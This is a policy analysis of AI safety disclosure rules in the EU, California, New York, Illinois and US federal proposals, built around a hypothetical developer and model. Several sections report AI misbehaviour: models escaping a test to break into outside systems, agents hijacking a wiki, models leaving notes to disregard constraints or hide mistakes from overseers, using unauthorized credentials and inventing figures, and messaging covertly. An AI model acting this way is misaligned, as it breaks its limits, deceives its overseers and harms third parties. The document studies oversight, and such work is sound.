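Most people will never read system cards, but a few specialists can read them and tell everyone else what they find. Transformer, for instance, cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses companies' safety work. He noticed that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the level of security it would need if AGI arrived by 2026, as its chief executive had predicted.

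A more serious problem is that specialists may find nothing worth reporting. Companies can learn to write long documents that satisfy the law but contain little information, especially if lawyers check every sentence. Bommasani and colleagues call for clear standards on what to disclose and a plan for how people will use the information. They also want independent checks on companies' claims, and point to the history of the tobacco industry to show that a company can mislead the public even when good evidence is available.

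The harshest criticism of publication is that it lets lawmakers look tough without making anything safer. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay about SB 53, says the law requires companies to describe what they do, not to prove that it works. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, and a company may release a model that fails the company's own tests. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that failed defined safety tests. The essay rates SB 53 on four principles of AI oversight, giving it 2 out of 5 each for governance, safety and accountability and 1 for how it deals with training data, an average of 1.75. The school's companion piece, *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), finds only partial or vague alignment across ten principles.

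The essay points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity. It suggests lawmakers chose disclosure partly because it doesn't threaten the business of some very powerful companies.

These comparisons show that disclosure isn't enough, which few of its supporters deny. But the crash might have been worse without it. The same criticism applies to confidential reports, since a Model Report is also a company's description of its own work. The AI Office can do more than California mainly because the Commission can test a model and restrict its sale. So the essay makes a good case for stronger powers and standards, but not for keeping the reports secret.

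It is less clear whether disclosure makes stronger rules harder to pass. In California, the stricter bill failed first, and the disclosure law came a year later. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a follow-up to the California report, argues that SB 53 will produce evidence for later laws and shouldn't be the final one. ARI's paper argues against the opposite outcome, in which Congress would adopt SB 53's approach as the national standard. If Congress did that and also stopped states from going further, disclosure would have replaced other rules.

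### A public list of judgement calls

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) suggests one remedy for vague documents. She argues that companies make many safety choices that better science can't settle, such as when to stop testing, and that their reports often present these choices as technical matters.

Her first example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused testers' requests to do something dangerous, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. This could overstate the danger, while counting refusals as failures could miss it. OpenAI disclosed its choice, but the card did not say that it was a value judgement. Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Her third is Anthropic's decision not to give Britain's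 AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, days before Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it.

Martino Lena thinks each of these decisions may be defensible. She wants the AI Office to keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where such choices arise. Companies would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principle, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide. The Office could then compare companies and ask why one of them kept making unusual choices. She proposes adding this to the next revision of the Code.

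If Alder and its competitors all had to explain how they count refusals, for example, a researcher could quickly see which companies' test scores were comparable. That would be an improvement on documents that each company organises in its own way. But the public would benefit only if the companies' answers were published along with the list. Companies could also fill in the entries with stock phrases, so the Office would still need to challenge weak answers.

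American lawmakers might find the idea harder to copy. Bommasani and colleagues explain that under US free-speech law, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A company's test scores fit that description better than its reasons for deciding that a model is safe enough.

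## Laws that publish some safety information and keep the rest confidential

Supporters of tiered disclosure think lawmakers can serve both the regulator and the public, because voters and customers usually don't need the parts of a safety report that are dangerous or commercially valuable. Alder could leave those parts out and still publish how it tested Heron and why it went ahead with the release.

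When a law requires both public and confidential reports, officials can also compare the two and penalise a company whose public account is misleading. Government-only reporting doesn't allow this check because it produces no public account.

The hard part is deciding where the line goes and who draws it. Tiering also leaves the candour problem unsolved.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

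### What California makes companies publish

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

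- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. Outsiders can see when a company drops a promise, though perhaps a month late.

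The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card is enough if it contains all this. Unlike Measure 10.2 of the EU Code, the law doesn't let a company decide that a summary is unnecessary.

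The summary can be short, though, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail. Alder might write only that it had tested whether Heron could help with biological weapons and judged the risk acceptable with safeguards in place. It wouldn't have to publish its scores or describe the comparison group.

Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, Alder might say that it removed two sentences about a way around Heron's biology filter because they would help attackers. The exemption for trade secrets is narrower than the EU Code's exemption for "sensitive commercial information", but no official has to approve a redaction.

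SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could cover an interview or an advertisement. Alder would break the law if its trial found that Heron helps novices make a biological weapon and it announced the opposite. It would have a defence if a competent trial had missed the ability, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

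### What California keeps confidential

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

Developers also report critical safety incidents to the OES. The law lists four kinds:

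1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind requires no actual harm, so it could cover some near misses. An event like the Mythos 5.1 sandbox escape would count only if the model had deceived its developer and the other conditions were met.

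The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the OES form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and a short description, and states whether internal use was involved. A complete EU report must contain much more. California also lets members of the public report incidents, though the OES doesn't have to review their reports.

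Incident reports and internal-deployment summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The OES and the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets. In the EU, a journalist who asks for such a report or summary can at least argue that an exception doesn't apply.

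From January 2027, the OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. The report may reveal very little, because the threshold for an incident is high and the OES may have only one to describe in some years.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to give officials a fuller version of what the public reads, as tiered disclosure is usually expected to do. A company doesn't have to send the OES an unredacted framework or the detailed test results for a released model, so unless there is an incident, the OES may know no more about that model than the public does. California's confidential tier mainly covers internal deployment and incidents, whereas the EU's AI Office gets the whole Model Report.

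### Whistleblowers and penalties in California

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

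These rules don't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. They help information reach officials, who may keep it confidential. Staff whom the rules don't cover must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year. The EU's maximum fine is far higher. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them too.

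### New York's version

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of the law would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public. The amendments removed both provisions, along with the protections for whistleblowers. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from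 $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York now divides public from confidential information in almost the same way as California. Companies publish a framework and a transparency report, which they can redact on the same grounds as in California. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts them from public-records requests. But companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, while California gives them 15 days after discovering it.

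Two additions in New York's law could give the public more information. The law requires large developers to register with the office and name their major owners, and the office will publish a list of registered developers (New York State Senate, 2026). The office can also consider new publication requirements by regulation, for example on what companies disclose after an incident. California's law gives the OES no comparable general power, so the state's legislature would have to add such requirements. New York's first annual report on incidents is due in 2028 and can include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

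### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports. Companies must register with the state from January 2027. They must also report incidents from then, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, and publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028.

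Illinois also divides information between public and confidential as California does, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The public summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable, which would make them easier for researchers to compare. The law protects the same kinds of whistleblowers as California's and has the same maximum penalties as New York's.

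The main difference is the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance.

### Models that never reach the public

All three state laws require a company to publish a report when it releases a model. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff may therefore publish nothing about that model for months, although its framework must describe how it manages internal risks in general. The state receives confidential summaries in the meantime, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployment.

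Their April 2026 paper on internal deployment tries to fill this gap. It covers any model that a developer uses for tasks that shape its research or operations, such as writing training code or generating training data. A model that customers can also use still counts if it does this work. The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Main risk of disclosure |
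|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and programming; big differences from the models that customers can use | Competitors learn about research plans |
| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they usually work without human steering | Competitors learn how the company works; bad publicity |
| Safety measures | What monitoring is in place; how the company tried to defeat it; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards |
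| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many staff have access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Weak internal practices become public |

Charnock and colleagues suggest three ways to limit the harm. A company can keep its public statement general, for instance by saying that models help generate training data without saying at which stage. It can redact passages that would be sensitive even in a general report. It can also share the details with auditors, other trusted evaluators or regulators through secure channels, such as encrypted file transfers, with confidentiality agreements where necessary.

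They also distinguish between alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. A company can usually describe its alignment training without revealing a weakness, but an exact description of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. So a public report could include quite a lot about how Alder trains Heron to behave, but much less about the software that monitors it.

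Some companies already publish this kind of information. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with an early version of Mythos. But both companies chose what to reveal. A company whose monitoring had failed might be much less willing to publish, and Charnock and colleagues accept that none of their three methods fully removes the risk to a company's reputation. Even a confidential report could lead a regulator to conclude that the company's practices are inadequate. The researchers think this risk is worth taking because the company would find its weaknesses before those weaknesses caused a serious incident.

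If companies can't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four items first:

1. what worrying behaviour the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
2. how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
3. which safety measures are in place
4. what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They argue that a separate report would be better than a section in a system card, because system cards appear only at release and may leave out internal work that didn't contribute to that model. SB 53 already has a similar quarterly schedule, but only for confidential summaries. Publishing even the first and third items every quarter would give outsiders information about internal models that no US state now requires companies to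 publish regularly.

The proposal doesn't settle who decides what is too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to decide until the risks of disclosure are clearer. The EU Code has the same weakness.

### One break-in under three sets of rules

In the earlier example, criminals used Heron to break into a payroll company's network on 30 August 2027, and Alder found out on 9 September. Suppose that Heron's training took more than 10^26 operations and that Alder's revenue is above $500 million, so the state laws apply as well as the EU's. The criminals directed the attack themselves and caused $40 million in losses.

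Alder would still have to report the break-in to the AI Office, but not to California or New York. The losses are far below $1 billion, the criminals supervised Heron throughout, nobody was hurt, and Heron didn't deceive Alder.

Both states would treat the attack as a critical safety incident if Heron had carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, hit hundreds of payroll companies and caused more than $1 billion in damage. The table applies if Alder knows all these facts on 9 September.

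| What happens | EU, if Alder has signed the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder releases Heron on 1 June | AI Office: Model Report that day, or an interim report then and the full one by 22 June. Public: a summary only if necessary | Public: transparency report by 1 June, with summaries of risk assessments | Same as California |
| Criminals direct the break-in and cause $40 million in losses | AI Office by 14 September | No report required | No report required |
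| Heron acts without human oversight and causes over $1 billion in damage | AI Office by 14 September | OES by 24 September | Department of Financial Services by 12 September |
| The larger attack also puts hospital patients in imminent danger | AI Office by 14 September, or by 11 September if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Police or another suitable authority by 10 September, as well as the OES report | Same authority by 10 September, as well as the department's report |
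| The public asks what happened | Authorities may issue a warning, but don't have to publish the report | Report exempt from public-records requests; anonymised information goes to the legislature and governor | Same as California |

In practice, the states might learn of an incident long after it happens. Losses from a large cyberattack can take weeks to add up, and California's 15-day reporting period starts only at the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's reporting period can start earlier because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough.

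The EU regulator therefore learns about many more incidents, while the two states do more to inform people before one happens. If Alder's catastrophic risk assessment covered hacking, the payroll company could have read a summary of it in June and strengthened its defences. None of the three arrangements requires Alder or the authorities to tell other businesses about the attack while those businesses might still stop a similar one.

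### Whether anyone checks the published part

Suppose Alder's transparency report says that outside evaluators spent 200 hours testing whether Heron could attack computer networks. A reader can't tell whether this is true, and California doesn't require Alder to send the OES any evidence. ARI complained about this gap in November 2025. It expects officials to enforce the law only in "fairly egregious cases".

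ARI also objects that a truthful report may describe very poor safety work. Under SB 53, a company can publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing about catastrophic risk. If it discovers such a risk in a released model, the law requires it to reduce the risk only as far as its framework promises. The company can also weaken its framework later.

Supporters of tiered disclosure can reply that an auditor could check the documents without publishing the secrets in them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, requires a large developer to hire an auditor with access to expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

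The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these documents on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material failures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it.

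In the example, an auditor could ask for the evaluators' contract and records to check whether they spent 200 hours on the tests. The auditor could also judge whether Alder's redactions were necessary, which nobody reading only the public version can do. Audits are therefore a good answer to the complaint that nobody verifies the published part.

The audit doesn't resolve the complaint about standards, because the auditor checks whether Alder has kept its promises and met the law's disclosure duties. If Alder had promised only a brief test of Heron's hacking ability and carried it out, the auditor could report full compliance. The auditor may recommend improvements only to how Alder ensures compliance.

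Another weakness is that the audits are annual, so Alder could release Heron and replace it before an auditor's findings appeared. Alder also chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. State officials could watch for this, but the law lets Alder redact the copy it gives them too.

New York could address the problem of standards first. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the state's new office to adopt minimum standards for published frameworks by July 2028. If the bill passes, a company with a weak framework could break the law even if it follows that framework perfectly. But New York dropped its audit requirement, and Illinois sets no minimum standard for how safe a model must be. Audits against a demanding standard would answer both of ARI's main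 objections, but no state requires them yet.

### Proposals in Congress

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, would similarly combine publication, confidential reporting and audits. It would create tiers of duties based on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among those duties. Model cards are usually public descriptions of a model, much like California's transparency reports, while incident reports would mainly help the government respond to incidents.

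By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two rival proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would change what officials learn in different ways:

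- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would rely more on what companies report and what evaluations find.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials would need the evidence before release, which the EU Code doesn't guarantee.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see problems for themselves instead of waiting for a written report.

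Approval and resident evaluators would give officials far more information than SB 53 does, but wouldn't by themselves tell the public anything.

The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so companies would still have to publish the documents that California requires. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), this draft would instead override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

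The states have already planned for federal incident-reporting rules. California and New York let a developer follow a federal rule instead of their own if state officials have designated it as equivalent or stricter. New York would still get copies of the reports, but California's SB 53 doesn't guarantee that California would. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if that rule also required independent audits.

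The White House is also pushing companies towards audits without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The public will learn the findings only if the companies or the government publish them. Illinois will require publication for its own audits from 2028.

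## Whether regulators can do the job with information only they hold

Government-only reporting works only if officials hear about problems early and can act on them. Events in 2026 partly test this, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems in the months before the Commission gained the power to fine the two companies.

### Who heard about each incident, and when

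In early July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal security test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that in May and June, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks without a person guiding each step) took over a German programming wiki and posted more than 18,000 messages there. Independent researchers say OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

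| Incident | When the company knew | When the AI Office heard | When the public heard, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 21 July at the latest | Before the public did, according to a Commission official | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | By 31 July at the latest | Before the public did, according to the same official | 31 July, from Anthropic |
| German wiki | Weeks before the public did | By 7 September; the Commission won't give the date | 4 September, from Reuters and outside researchers |
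| RubyGems | By 18 September at the latest | No formal report by 18 September, though the Office knew of the incident | 11 September, from independent researchers |

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents make a better case for confidential reporting. The official's remark comes from an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, so the exact order of events is uncertain. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. At the time, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for staying silent. Both companies then told the public, which the AI Act did not require. METR published its own investigation of the breach in August.

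The wiki and RubyGems incidents went differently. The Nightingale Collective, a research group, described the wiki takeover, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no monitoring had caught it. It isn't clear how the company's leaders first found out.

In all four cases, the public first heard the news from a company, a journalist or a researcher. The Commission spoke only afterwards, although it could have issued a warning under the confidentiality rules.

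The wiki and RubyGems incidents are evidence against relying on companies to report themselves, but weaker evidence for a duty to publish. OpenAI would have had to decide whether such a duty covered the wiki, as it did with the EU's reporting duty, and could have stayed silent under either. The researchers also didn't need a company document to find the takeover, because the agents had left their messages on a site anyone could edit.

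The outsiders' contribution was attention, some of which a company could have supplied itself. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code of Practice lists monitoring public forums among the methods a company may use to watch its models after release.

### The missing date on the wiki report

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He said the Commission was looking into the incident and was in close contact with OpenAI, but he would not say when the report had arrived.

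The date matters legally because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. The date would also help explain why OpenAI sent the report.

If the report arrived in August, before any journalist had the story, confidential reporting worked as its supporters expect, because OpenAI told officials about an embarrassing event while keeping it from everyone else. If the report arrived between 4 and 7 September, the news coverage probably prompted it, and the case supports the critics. The Commission knows when the report arrived, but until it discloses the date, nobody else can use the wiki as evidence for either view.

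News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and the AFP story in The Star both say that it had, and AFP quotes Regnier directly, so a report probably exists. Still, it is odd that specialist reporters in Brussels disagreed about this eleven days after the Commission's statement. A public list giving only the date and subject of each report would have settled the question.

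OpenAI may not have owed the Commission a report. Hennis finds that the wiki doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account describes serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Next Web explains that the Code's deadlines don't clearly apply either, since nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission published a reporting template for incidents involving systemic-risk models in November 2025, but has not said which duty OpenAI was fulfilling by reporting the wiki.

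A voluntary report would be good evidence for the candour argument, since the company would have told the regulator more than the law required. The strength of that evidence also depends on the date of the report, because a company whose agents are already in the news gives up very little by reporting them.

The facts of the RubyGems case are disputed. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. There was little to report if OpenAI is right, but if the researchers are right, the company failed to report an attempted attack, though perhaps not one serious enough to fall under the Act. The AI Office can demand the company's records and form a view, while other people have only the two accounts.

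Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, because it reported the Hugging Face breach but not the lesser events. That inference is much weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident.

### Models that were never released

Much of what happened in July may fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. As MLex (2026) explains, the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The Commission might say that such a model has ended up in real-world conditions, while a company could answer that the phrase refers to planned tests.

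Lawyers and officials have taken several positions:

- Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, a Taiwanese news report, relays his view.
- The same report cites an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face serves customers in the EU.
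- Bloomberg noted that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, in which case the exemption might not protect the companies.
- Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Hugging Face breach is easier to bring under the Act than some later incident might be, because one of the two models involved had been released. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. According to The Next Web, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the German wiki were also running on an unreleased model.

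The official reads the Act as covering an escaped model that broke into a company with European customers, but perhaps not one that broke into a company without any. The AI Office's right to know about a developer's failed containment would then depend on whose systems the model happened to reach.

If Scannell is right, the Office has to rely on developers to volunteer information about unreleased models, and it wouldn't have Model Reports on them yet either. Some lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should amend the Act. But Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, believes the Act already gives the Commission the powers it needs against rogue agents.

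This gap has little to do with confidentiality. California's duty to publish a transparency report also begins at release, so the public would not have learned about an unreleased model from such a report in July.

### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misbehaviour

On 5 September, the day after the wiki story appeared, OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised rules for disclosing such events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports that the company treated it as misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and not as a security incident. The distinction matters because the Code sets a deadline for cybersecurity breaches but none for misalignment that does no harm.

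OpenAI had been working without such rules for some time. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for the company's framework for reporting serious incidents and found none (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

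The new framework came out on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the deadlines:

| Track | When OpenAI tells the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
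| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later than the other two |

The slowest track matters most because the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems incidents all involved third parties, so the public could wait longest to hear about the cases most like them. A delay can be justified, for example to give the third party time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but that security and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

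OpenAI published its first six cases on the same day:

1. During training, an unreleased model in the Astra family left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 of them.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, also in training, left itself notes about hiding mistakes from the people overseeing it.
3. A model that couldn't find some earnings figures used credentials it had no permission to use, then invented the figures.
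4. Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in one case to create a source they could cite.
5. Models in separate training tasks used an internal software repository to exchange messages.
6. Agents told to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites.

None of these seems as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and probably none meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. A company following only the EU's incident rules could therefore have kept all six from the AI Office, unless one of them undermined a Model Report. The public learned more from this voluntary release than OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator in an incident report. However, the earliest case, from October 2025, took eleven months to become public.

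The framework is also relevant to the candour argument, because bad publicity in September led to more disclosure. OpenAI promised the framework because outsiders had exposed the wiki incident. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said the company hoped to inform "shared standards and regulations". But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company can tell how many other cases its staff found or decided not to pursue.

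Forlini points out that OpenAI can still conceal incidents because the framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that lawmakers should ensure the public hears about the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

On 31 July, two days before its power to impose fines began, the EU added a 38-person enforcement team to the AI Office, according to 黃. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

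That is little more than one member of the team for each company. The workload is uneven, though. The Code's lead drafters assumed that at most 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. If there were 15, and the team did nothing else, each would get between two and three people. They would have to read the company's Model Reports, follow up incidents and check its answers, and some of them would also have to prepare cases that could survive a challenge in court. McNamara says the Office needs more staff and resources to match the models' growing capabilities and the danger they pose.

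Staff numbers alone don't show how competent the staff are. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, assesses them favourably in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says the approach before August was very cooperative. He found the August letters harder than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests, and he writes in a heading that the Office "has done its homework". Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

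According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in Dublin in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A regulator that depended entirely on the companies' goodwill might have accepted the volunteered documents.

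In November, the Commission sent the two companies a second round of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but more than three months after the July disclosures, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

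Both companies had answered by 24 November. The next day, Regnier refused to say how many incidents they had reported.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could decide that month, though the decision might slip to January. Officially, the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law, and it has fined nobody.

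A decision in December would come about five months after the Hugging Face breach. The Commission couldn't use its new powers for the first month, and it had to consider whether the Act applied. That makes the delay easier to defend, but it wouldn't help a business that an escaped model attacked in the meantime.

### Checking what companies say

So far, most of what the public knows about the Office's supervision concerns letters and replies. A company could mislead the Office in a reply as easily as in a Model Report, and would risk a fine only if someone found out.

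Regulators can also learn about problems from employees. The Commission launched a whistleblower tool for the AI Act in November 2025, according to the law firm Sorainen. The Office also has a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on AI models. These suit cases like the wiki, where people inside OpenAI knew for weeks about something the outside world did not. Someone who had doubts about the delay could have told the Office without going to a newspaper. But an employee has to know that the tool exists, trust it and believe the event is worth reporting, and the legal definition gives little help in deciding what is worth reporting.

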